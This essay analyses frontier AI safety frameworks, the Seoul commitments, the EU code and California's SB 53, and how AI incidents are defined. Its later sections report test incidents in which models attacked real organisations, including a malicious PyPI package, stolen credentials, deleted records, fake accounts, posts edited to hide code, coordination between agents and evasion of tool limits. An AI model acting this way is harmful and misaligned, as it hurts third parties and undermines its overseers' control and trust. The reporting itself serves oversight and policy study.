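Small members may be content with this. Good guidance is expensive to write, and a government that is just beginning to test AI can use the American and British work for free. Members can ignore any advice that does not suit them. Much of the advice should also be sound whoever wrote it. For example, it is good practice in any country to keep test questions separate, record which version of a model was tested and read the model's answers for signs of cheating.

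The American influence is therefore easier to see in the choice of subject than in any particular recommendation. Without AI 800-2, the UK could probably have written guidance of similar quality from its own protocols. It might have begun with elicitation or agents, where it had done more work of its own, and the members might have kept their point about languages. The American draft probably came first because of timing rather than money, since CAISI had so little funding. CAISI had a full text on automated evaluation ready when the Network needed one, and its work with American developers gave it experience that most other members lacked.

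Singapore is the best evidence that a small member can gain influence by doing useful work. It led or helped to lead all three joint tests, and its software, Moonshot, appears beside the UK's whenever the guidance recommends a package. Moonshot gave the other members a practical reason to work in Singapore's format, an advantage that a company can also gain by writing reference software. But some of Singapore's work did not influence the guidance, which leaves out languages and does not cite the joint tests. The guidance does advise evaluators to check marking models against human judgement, and perhaps to use more than one. The third test supports both points, but so do several of the papers the Network cites.

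The Network plans to emphasize agents in its next guidance. Singapore and the UK led the joint work on agents, and the United States was not among the nine participants named in the report. But AI 800-2 already covers some agent systems, and CAISI said in January that it expected to write guidelines for other types of evaluation. If CAISI finishes one of these guidelines before the Network starts drafting, the members will again have to decide whether to begin from an American text or from their own tests.

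## From one company's safety policy to a common template

The Network's guidance explains how to measure what a model can do, but not what the developer should do if the result is alarming. Developers set that out in a safety framework, a published policy stating which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. By the end of 2025, eleven other companies had published their own, a European code of practice contained similar duties, and California had passed a law requiring large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Anthropic was much smaller than Google or OpenAI when it published its framework, so its size does not explain why the idea spread.

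### An evaluator's idea and a company's text

The idea came largely from the non-profit METR, then called ARC Evals. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) describes a policy in which a developer states how capable a model it can handle safely with its current protections, and at what point it would have to stop until those protections improve. METR wanted each policy to cover capability limits, protections, evaluation, the response if a model passes a limit, and accountability.

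In one of METR's examples, a developer tests whether a model could guide someone through making a biological weapon. If it could, the developer has to stop users from getting that help and stop anyone from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If the developer can't keep users from getting that help, it should not let anyone use the model, even inside the company. If it can't prevent theft of the weights, it should secure them as well as it can and build no more models with such abilities until its security is good enough.

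METR thought that people who disagreed about the danger could accept the same policy. Those who feared catastrophe would expect the tests to halt development soon, while those who thought the worry premature would expect the tests to find nothing. METR also hoped that companies would try out the policies quickly, and that regulators would then benefit from the companies' experience and the staff who had gained it. It did not want the policies to replace regulation, and it expected outsiders to ask for stricter standards than companies set for themselves.

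Anthropic (2023) published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September, a week before METR's page appeared. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the American biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. It placed a chess program at level 1 and Anthropic's own best model at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or completed half of a set of tasks testing whether it could survive and copy itself without human help.

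Each level came with measures for storing and releasing a model. At level 3, Anthropic had to make it unlikely that criminals could steal the model, and have experts try to break its safeguards before release. The company promised to pause training if its models' abilities advanced faster than these measures. It left level 4 undefined, but promised to write the tests for it before training a level 3 model.

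In its announcement, Anthropic credited ARC Evals (now METR) with originating the approach and thanked it for help with the tests of autonomy. Anthropic also hoped that other developers would adopt the system and compete to be safer in a "race to the top". Its policy turned METR's outline into a finished example that other companies could study and adapt.

### The Seoul commitments

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Both tied safeguards to capability thresholds, but each used its own terms. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares later versions. In those versions, OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical. It requires safeguards before releasing a model that reaches High, and during development for one that reaches Critical. Google DeepMind recommends security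 levels that rise with the danger, from level 2 for a model that gives real help with weapons to level 4 for one that could automate AI research.

On 21 May 2024, days after Google's framework appeared, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company should set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, explain how it will stay below them, and not develop or release a model if it cannot. The companies promised to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in France in February 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had detailed policies, as METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) notes, so it was mainly the other 13 that had new policies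 to write.

Four more companies joined later, making 20. By METR's count in December 2025, 12 companies had published a framework. All 12 described safeguards for released models and some form of accountability, and 11 described how they would protect model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Only seven said they would try to draw out a model's full abilities during testing.

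METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had published nothing, including the French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. Nine of the 20 signatories had published the thresholds that were the main point of the promise.

The frameworks also differ in what they put under the same heading. Anthropic describes one threshold in words, as the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use weapons of mass destruction. Elon Musk's company xAI uses numbers, and will release a model that answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and is dishonest less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. Both companies have a threshold in METR's sense, but a shared template that sets headings but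 no pass marks leaves each company to decide how much risk to accept.

METR, which proposed the template's original components, still influences it through comparisons that show later companies which elements a framework usually has. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, has published its own brief on the components of a framework. Microsoft says in its framework that it will help develop best practice through the Forum, among other places. The Forum therefore gave companies their own venue to compare approaches while governments were still deciding what to require.

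### The European code and SB 53

The European Union's code of practice sets out how developers of general-purpose models can meet their obligations under the AI Act. Independent experts drafted it for the European Commission, with comments from companies, academics and campaigners. Its safety chapter covers the most powerful models, in principle those trained with more than 10^25 calculations, though the Commission's AI Office can exempt a model or add a smaller one. According to METR (2026), companies that signed the code have had to follow it since August 2025, and enforcement is due to begin a year later. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

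California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) passed in September 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the European threshold. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains that developers with large revenues have stricter duties than the rest. The table follows five elements from Anthropic's first policy into the public texts.

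| | Anthropic, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | EU code, 2025 | SB 53, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Safety levels based on capability | Company sets limits for intolerable risk | Measurable tiers, at least one not yet reached | Company describes its own |
| Evaluation before release | During training, and before release at level 3 | Before release, and during training "as appropriate" | Full risk assessment before release | Company publishes a summary of its assessments |
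| Security | Stricter at each level | "Robust" controls, no levels | Adequate for the risk | Company describes its practices |
| Conditions for stopping | Pause training or delay release | No development or release if risk stays above the limit | Proceed only if the risk is acceptable | No general duty to stop |
| Outside review | Expert attacks on safeguards at level 3 | Company considers outside results "as appropriate" | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | Company describes its use of outsiders |

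Thresholds appear in every column, but the duty to stop is weaker in California. SB 53 requires a large developer to review its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model, but does not specify what result should prevent the release. The developer must also "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, so a false or broken promise can become a legal problem as well as an embarrassment.

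Enforcing that duty is harder. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions. The group also quotes Governor Gavin Newsom as saying the law "does a little, not enough".

The European code gives companies less discretion. A signatory must use at least state-of-the-art methods to draw out a model's abilities, while only seven of the 12 frameworks METR reviewed mention doing so. It must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months on any model that is among its most capable on the market. But the signatory still defines its own risk tiers and is the first to judge whether it has stayed within them.

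### What regulators added and what they gave up

Listing the additions is easier than proving that companies opposed each one. The Seoul text asks companies to consider outside evaluations, whereas the European code requires them unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator. The code also requires every signatory to assess the risk of harmful manipulation. OpenAI tracked persuasion in its first framework but dropped it in April 2025, leaving biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI signed the code anyway, so it still has to assess manipulation for European regulators.

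Meta's refusal to sign shows that at least one large developer disliked the code as a whole, but not which clauses other companies resisted. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025) matches the code's measures with what companies already do. A measure with an industry precedent is less likely to have been imposed against every company's wishes, though a company that does something voluntarily may still object when a regulator makes it compulsory.

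In California, the industry's objections had more effect on what legislators left out. According to Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, an earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them for safety, pay for an outside audit every year and keep the ability to shut them down. Both chambers passed it in 2024, but Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts for a new approach. Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, then expanded SB 53 to follow their advice, according to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described SB 53 as much narrower than SB 1047, with a "very light-touch approach".

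Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by technology companies weakened SB 53 further. Late amendments also reduced the number of people who could claim whistleblower protection, as Winshell (2025) describes in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The law still protects some whistleblowers and requires companies to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. The Seoul commitments include neither provision. The two laws' rules on reporting incidents also go beyond those commitments.

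AI companies disagreed about SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed. The law would be easier to follow for a company that had already published a framework than for a rival that still had to write one. Microsoft and Google sought the same kind of advantage when they put forward a format or protocol they already used. But Anthropic also accepted an obligation that a court could enforce, and by 2025 most of its main rivals had frameworks too, so its competitive gain was probably small.

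### The pause disappears from Anthropic's policy

For more than two years, Anthropic's policy included its promise to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) restated the promise and called for "exportable" methods of managing risk, meaning ones that others could adopt. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) replaced the policy with version 3.0, which no longer commits the company to pause on its own if its safeguards fall behind.

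One reason was that the thresholds had proved hard to measure. Anthropic's models passed most of its quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low. But those results did not show that a novice could make a weapon in a laboratory with a model's help. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended. Anthropic had applied its level 3 safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution, but it had a weak case for asking other companies or governments to act while it was uncertain about the risk.

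The other reasons had more to do with acting alone. Anthropic thought governments had moved slowly and become more interested in competitiveness than safety. It also doubted that any one company could meet the strictest security requirements, citing a RAND report that called the highest standard of protection for model weights "currently not possible". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also gave "heightened competition" as a reason.

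Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It adds a public list of safety goals, which Anthropic will grade itself on but does not treat as firm commitments. It also adds a report every three to six months on the risks of Anthropic's models. Outside experts must review these reports in some circumstances, though Anthropic said in February that its models did not yet require outside review.

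*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that many people who followed the company closely thought it had broken its word. They asked why any other company should make such a commitment if Anthropic could not. The objection is serious because much of the policy's value to others lay in Anthropic's willingness to accept a burdensome rule before its rivals did.

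METR had foreseen the problem in 2023. It suggested that a company might continue its work if its rivals' work posed an unacceptable risk and it had tried everything else, including pressing hard for regulation. The company would then have to tell its staff, its board and the government that its own work was no longer safe. Google's framework has a related condition. It recommends the highest security level for automated AI research only as a measure the whole field must adopt. A company that pauses can't count on others to follow simply because it moved first. In the coordination game, the second developer gains by matching the first, but a developer whose rival pauses may gain more by continuing to train than by pausing too.

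The public texts did not all change with Anthropic's policy. Anthropic could not rewrite the European code, under which it may go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable. California's SB 53 requires a company to comply with the framework it has published, so removing a promise generally removes the legal duty to keep it. The company must still publish the changed framework and justify any important change. Anthropic meets the law's requirements partly through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, so California cannot necessarily enforce a promise in the Responsible Scaling Policy.

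Such policies can also change much faster than the laws that rely on them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0. This speed lets Anthropic correct a bad threshold quickly, but a regulator that relies on the policy has to keep checking which promises are still in it.

### SB 53 after a year

The most detailed account of how California is applying the law is *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper by Scott Singer and colleagues. It describes how companies design their own safety practices, because they hold much of the technical expertise, and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies check the claims. Singer and colleagues also see the law as a way to gather evidence about what the companies are finding. Governments need to know more about this first, because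 acting too early may entrench bad rules and waiting may leave people exposed.

The law leaves California to decide exactly which companies it covers, how detailed a framework must be, and which incident reports deserve attention first. If officials accept a few general paragraphs about thresholds, other companies will learn that this is enough. Singer and colleagues think these early choices will affect how California manages AI risks for years. They also want the state to build its capacity for evaluation, because verification depends on people who can tell whether a company's tests were any good.

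The choices also matter outside California. New York and Illinois have passed broadly similar laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with SB 53. A company selling nationwide will probably prefer one framework that satisfies all three states, so California's interpretation of SB 53 may become the working standard elsewhere.

Auditing remains mostly voluntary. A law called SB 813 lets the state approve independent organisations to assess AI models, but as Moses points out, no developer has to hire one. Another, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register from 2029. Neither sets a standard that a model has to meet before release.

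On 18 November 2026, eight days after Carnegie's report appeared, California proposed to take much of the choice away from companies. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises recommendations that the state set baseline standards for all AI developers and require independent testing during training, development and release. The state could also order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to design its own successors. None of this is law yet. Moses noted the day before that AI laboratories tend to oppose giving governments the power to shut down their models, so the shutdown power is the part that most clearly conflicts with what the industry wants.

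### Who gave the idea its shape

Anthropic says that its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones "within a few months", although Google took eight months. It also says that the principles behind these policies informed the laws in California, New York and Europe. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* agrees that company frameworks served as a foundation for all three laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a "coevolution between governments and companies", and says that countries and American states still disagree about key definitions and scope.

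The order of events fits Anthropic's account, but it would look much the same if everyone had been following METR. The details fit METR's influence better, because the parts that spread (limits, protections, evaluation, a planned response and accountability) were all in its outline. Anthropic added numbered safety levels, which neither OpenAI nor the two public texts adopted. A few companies have something similar, such as G42 in the United Arab Emirates, which uses four levels of security and four of safeguards for release. Anthropic's main contribution was probably to show that a leading developer would commit to such a policy, and METR's outline might have remained a proposal without that example.

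The people involved also formed a small community. Anthropic consulted ARC Evals and the researcher Paul Christiano when it wrote its first tests of autonomy, and METR credits Christiano with much of the idea behind such policies. The name Michael Chen appears on METR's guide to the regulations, on Stelling and colleagues' study and on Carnegie's report, which lists him as now working for the California office that receives companies' safety reports. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar helped lead the expert group behind SB 53, helped write the Carnegie report and has since joined Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised on the report, is now at OpenAI.

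These moves came after the work in question, so they are not evidence that the companies directed it. But they help explain why documents from a company, a charity and a state legislature use the same concepts. Governments needed the few people who understood dangerous-capability tests. The expertise explanation is most plausible here, but the small number of experts also meant that fewer people were in a position to suggest a different approach.

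Regulators might well have reached the basic idea without any of them, because taking stricter precautions with more dangerous things was not new. Anthropic took its levels from biosafety, compared its policy with safety testing in the car and aviation industries, and acknowledged proposals already under discussion in Britain, the EU and the United States. Lobbying explains little about why the idea spread, though it helps explain why SB 53 lacks the audits and shutdown duty of SB 1047.

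The companies' influence is easier to see in who sets the thresholds. Governments classify dangerous organisms and decide when an aircraft is safe enough to fly. If they had started from those examples, they might have tried to set the thresholds for AI themselves. Instead they started from policies in which each company chose its own, and both the Seoul commitments and SB 53 kept that arrangement. California can penalise a company for ignoring its threshold, but has little power over one that sets the threshold too high. The November recommendations would change this if legislators adopted them, but the state would then need enough expertise of its own to set a threshold that Anthropic had found difficult to measure after two years of testing.

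## Who defines an AI incident

SB 53 lets each company set its own danger thresholds, but California's legislature wrote the law's incident definition. An incident definition determines which events involving AI must be counted or reported, and whether outsiders hear about a near miss or something that went wrong inside a test. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta models got into real organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. There were no known injuries, so a regulator who counted only injuries and very large losses would have recorded none of these events.

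### The official definitions

The OECD has the broadest scheme. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, and an AI hazard as one in which it plausibly could, so a near miss is a hazard. The harm can occur before the system is released, and harm to property includes financial loss and damage to an organisation's reputation, so a fairly small event can count as an incident.

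The EU's AI Act and SB 53 use narrower terms. The EU column below combines the Act with its code of practice for general-purpose models, which sets the deadlines for companies that sign it.

| | OECD | EU | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | AI incident | Serious incident | Critical safety incident |
| Harm to people | Any injury or harm to health | Death or serious harm to health | Death or injury after loss of control, or after someone steals or alters a model's weights |
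| Other harm | Harm to property, communities or the environment; disrupted infrastructure; breaches of rights | Serious harm to property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights | Harm from a catastrophic risk |
| Events without such harm | Counted separately, as hazards | Serious cybersecurity breaches, under the code | Deception of the developer that materially raises catastrophic risk |
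| Deadline | None | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent |

Under the code, a company has two days to tell the EU's AI Office about a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other cases. The OECD's definitions are not binding, and nobody has to report anything under them.

California sets a much higher threshold. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 describes a catastrophic risk as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The bill's clause on deception does not apply to a test designed to provoke deception. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that a company does not have to tell the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that receives incident reports, about even a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic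 risk.

The developer is also the first to decide whether an event qualifies as a critical safety incident. The law, as published on CounselStack, requires a report to include the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Members of the public can send reports too, but they rarely know what happens inside a company. LawAI adds that company reports may never become public. California's first annual report on the incidents it has reviewed is due on 1 January 2027, according to the state's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

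### Who wrote them

Government officials led most of the OECD's work. The co-chairs of its expert group came from the European Commission, NIST, the White House and a Slovenian research institute. Perset and Aranda, who work for the OECD, wrote the text after a review of more than 30 existing frameworks. They thank contributors from IBM, IKEA and Microsoft-owned GitHub, but list nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A business association also commented.

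Perset and Aranda based the OECD's definition of an incident partly on the "serious incident" in the EU's AI Act, which was then still a proposal, and their definition of a serious incident closely follows the EU's. The other visible influence came from people who already collected incidents. UL Research Institutes' *Digital Safety Research Institute Helps Define AI Safety Terminology* describes how two of its researchers drew on their experience developing the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue.

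The Commission proposed the Act, and the European Parliament and national governments then negotiated it. Outside experts drafted the code and advised California's legislators on SB 53. Companies, including frontier developers, lobbied on both laws, but no frontier developer supplied the starting text for any of these definitions, whereas Google did supply it for HTTP/2. Frontier developers have more influence over how the definitions are applied, because they usually hold the only full record of what their models did.

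### One test under three definitions

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which the model Claude Mythos 5 had to find a secret piece of data, called the flag, on a fictional company's network. Irregular, a firm that builds such tests, ran the environment. Anthropic told the model in its prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the model did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

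Mythos 5 found instructions telling the fictional company's programmers to install a software package that did not exist. It set out to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public library that most Python software comes from. It needed an email address to open an account, and first tried to get one by obtaining a phone number and the money to pay for it. It eventually found a free email service and uploaded the package, which stayed online for about an hour. Fifteen real systems installed it, including one that belonged to a security company. Mythos 5 used credentials from that system to enter the security company's database.

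Under the OECD's scheme this was probably an incident, since an intruder got into the security company's database and the company will have had costs as a result. Someone who saw no real damage would still have to call it a hazard. Either classification applies even though it happened in a test.

It is less clear whether the event counts as an incident under EU rules. The harm to property was probably not serious enough for the Act, though a breach of data-protection law might qualify if the database held Europeans' personal data. The code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches fits better. Anthropic has signed the code and identified the event on 24 July. A five-day limit would therefore have run out on 29 July, the day before the company told the public. In its July post, Anthropic says it notified Irregular, the affected organisations and PyPI. It does not mention a regulator, though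 it may have reported the event privately.

Anthropic disclosed the event publicly, although SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, almost certainly did not require a report. Nobody died, the damage was far below $1 billion, and Anthropic found no attempt by the model to deceive the company itself.

Another event from the same review shows how much the classification of an incident depends on its first description. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. In July, Anthropic said the model had taken credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In September, it added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Anyone relying on the July account would not have known about the deletion, which is much easier to classify as harm to property than reading the records would be.

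### From operational failure to misalignment

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test through an unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Anthropic began its review two days later. It searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, which it described as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the fault lay mainly in the test's set-up. Anthropic inferred that the models believed they were in a simulation, since they had been told so and repeatedly said so.

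The post also listed four ways in which Anthropic's incidents differed from OpenAI's. Anthropic had found its own incidents through an internal search, its models had used an open connection instead of breaking out, the failure was mainly operational, and its newest model had stopped after realising that its target was real. The first two points have held up, but six weeks later Anthropic's own researchers had undermined the other two.

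Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) still cited the operational failure but added two alignment issues: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. On 9 September, Anthropic called the models' actions "misaligned" and the incidents serious. It also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed.

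The change followed experiments in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 at various points in the PyPI run and edited what it saw to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown single pieces of evidence without the rest of the run, were much more likely to recognise a real system. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. When the researchers reran the model that had stopped by itself, it usually continued the attack, so the first stop may have been luck.

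In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of runs it had overlooked in its first search. It then searched about 481 million records and reported no others "of similar or worse severity", a standard it set and applied itself.

Even so, these corrections made Anthropic look worse, which is evidence that it wasn't simply choosing flattering words. If Anthropic cared only about its image, it could have left the July explanation alone, since outsiders had little basis for challenging it. But Anthropic also supports a coordinated slowdown of frontier AI development, and its September post cites the difficulty of testing for alignment as a reason to slow down. More alarming incidents strengthen the case for a slowdown. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes an analyst who mockingly summarized the July post as a boast: "We are much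 better than OpenAI. We got 3."

Anthropic then asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a list of practices. Tests should be solvable and have no internet access by default. Prompts should state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of as facts about the environment, and a monitor should be able to end a run. Outside testing resumed only with these practices in place, so the request was partly a condition. But the practices were fairly obvious by then. Almost four weeks earlier, after an incident of its own, UK AISI had announced tighter network controls, live monitoring and checks that tasks could be solved.

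### UK AISI's account of its own incident

On 28 July UK AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, staff stopped the tests within about an hour. The institute had run one cyber exercise 122 times across several models, with internet access deliberately switched on. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

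In the most serious sequence, Mythos 5 tried to push malicious code into a public software project through fake accounts. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. An agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind.

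The institute accepted part of the blame. It had not watched the runs as they happened, and in some of them a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude it could not solve the exercise within the rules. But agents also went beyond the rules in runs with adequate instructions.

UK AISI counted all this as one security incident, although it could have reported 10 or 19. The denominator matters as much as the count. Anthropic's first three incidents came from six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The 141,006 runs were widely varied, and most may never have reached the internet. In UK AISI's test, a single difficult exercise with an open connection, Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of 43 runs, or about one in five. Neither figure is much evidence of how Mythos 5 behaves in ordinary use, but a company or regulator could quote either as the rate of incidents.

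Accounts also differ on whether anyone was harmed. In August the institute said that its investigations "have not evidenced any resulting real-world harm". By October AISI (2026) had gone further, saying there was none, while still calling the incident serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes actions that "impacted real people and organizations". The event is an incident or a hazard under the OECD's definitions depending on whether it caused harm. A volunteer who has to deal with invented colleagues and malicious code has lost at least some time, but the OECD sets no minimum for how much loss counts as harm. UK AISI had a reason to prefer the milder description because it had run the test.

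Anthropic's choice of which events to assess together also affected its conclusions. In September it said its models had neither coordinated with other agents nor tried to conceal evidence. That was true of the four incidents it had studied, but the UK case, which it had left for a separate assessment, involved both. Its first response to that case, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), was about the need to discuss how to test agents safely. In October it called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

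By then UK AISI had studied the model's behaviour independently. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran simulated versions of the test and found that the model often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning says it is in a simulation. Under that rule, Anthropic could not have set aside the alignment problem in July based on what the models said.

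The two organisations still differ on why newer models did better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) presents the explanation as either better training or greater awareness of being tested. If awareness is the explanation, fewer incidents during tests may not mean that the models are safer outside them.

Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had lumped together several kinds of failure when discussing the summer's events. OpenAI's agents had found a way out, Anthropic and Meta had connected theirs to the internet by accident, and UK AISI had done so on purpose. In his view, nobody was monitoring the tests in any of these cases. A catalogue based on this view would list the testers' mistakes before the models' behaviour.

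### The Philadelphia tip

In October Anthropic disclosed more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). They involved four kinds of behaviour: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting around a fee or access token, and using link shorteners to evade limits on a browsing tool. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were significantly less severe than the earlier incidents. Some involved US federal, state and local government websites. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency, but did not name the agencies publicly, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weak points.

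Fortune and The Business Times reported that in July a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had sent a false tip to a police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably misled nobody, but the Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Anthropic based its ranking on the model's conduct and its effects, whereas the police complained about how long they had gone without knowing. None of the official deadlines would have helped the police, because the event falls well short of the harm that the EU and California require, and both count time only from when the developer finds out. A developer that takes seven months to notice an incident, as Anthropic did with the one from January, can therefore still report it on time.

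### New York and Paris

On 23 September the UN Security Council held a high-level meeting on AI. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, called for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked for fast and accurate systems for reporting and classifying incidents. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a notification system for incidents significant to global security.

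These proposals would produce quite different records of incidents. Amodei's threshold could leave out the Philadelphia tip and perhaps even the PyPI attack, while a definition as broad as the OECD's would include at least the attack. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, instead suggested making companies share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. OpenAI's models had broken into his company, so he had reason to want more than the developer's summary. Outsiders could use the traces to classify an event themselves, although publishing them could also expose the victims' weaknesses.

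In the Paris Declaration, signed on 9 November, the signatories "recognize the value" of strengthening existing arrangements to agree on incident classification. They also recognize the value of sharing timely information about serious cyber and "AI control" incidents and "other material precursor signals of serious harm", which could include near misses and events during tests. But the text on Government.nl defines none of these terms and sets no deadline. The signatories agreed only to explore whether a mechanism for cooperation would help.

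Nine governments signed the declaration: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Nine companies also signed: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The United States, China, Google, Meta and xAI did not. The declaration therefore has the support of two leading developers but not of the United States, where both are based. Until governments agree on how to classify incidents, the developers' own descriptions will probably remain the main source for everyone else. The developers are also planning their own incident rules.

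### What independent databases add

The AI Incident Database has recorded UK AISI's case as one entry, *Incident 1633*. The entry names OpenAI and Anthropic as the alleged developers, UK AISI as the alleged deployer, and software developers, open-source maintainers and GitHub users as those allegedly harmed. Yet according to its summary, no real-world harm was identified. These statements are in tension, but the entry at least records who was affected, which UK AISI's finding of no harm does not.

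A database like this also keeps the first account of an event alongside later ones and records events from different companies in one format. Its editors list a similar incident involving Meta alongside the UK case. Anyone can submit a report, and the editors can include an event without the developer's agreement. The database includes both a complaint about defamatory search suggestions and the death of a factory worker, so the number of entries is a poor guide to the amount of harm.

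The database's main weakness is its dependence on what others publish. The entry for the UK incident is based on the institute's own report and three pieces of press coverage that followed the disclosure. The editors could question UK AISI's wording, but they had no logs of their own. The victims may have no evidence either. In each of the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, a model entered a different organisation's systems. Anthropic said that the two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions, so without its disclosure the database might have had no entries for these incidents.

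### A higher bar or a convenient one

Anthropic's openness raised the standard in some ways. It published a lightly redacted record of the PyPI run, so others could check its reading of the most worrying case. It also gave METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation, and allowed employees to share confidential information. None of the three official definitions requires that much. OpenAI's earlier disclosure had prompted Anthropic's search, and Anthropic in turn encouraged other laboratories to search their own records. Meta later disclosed its case.

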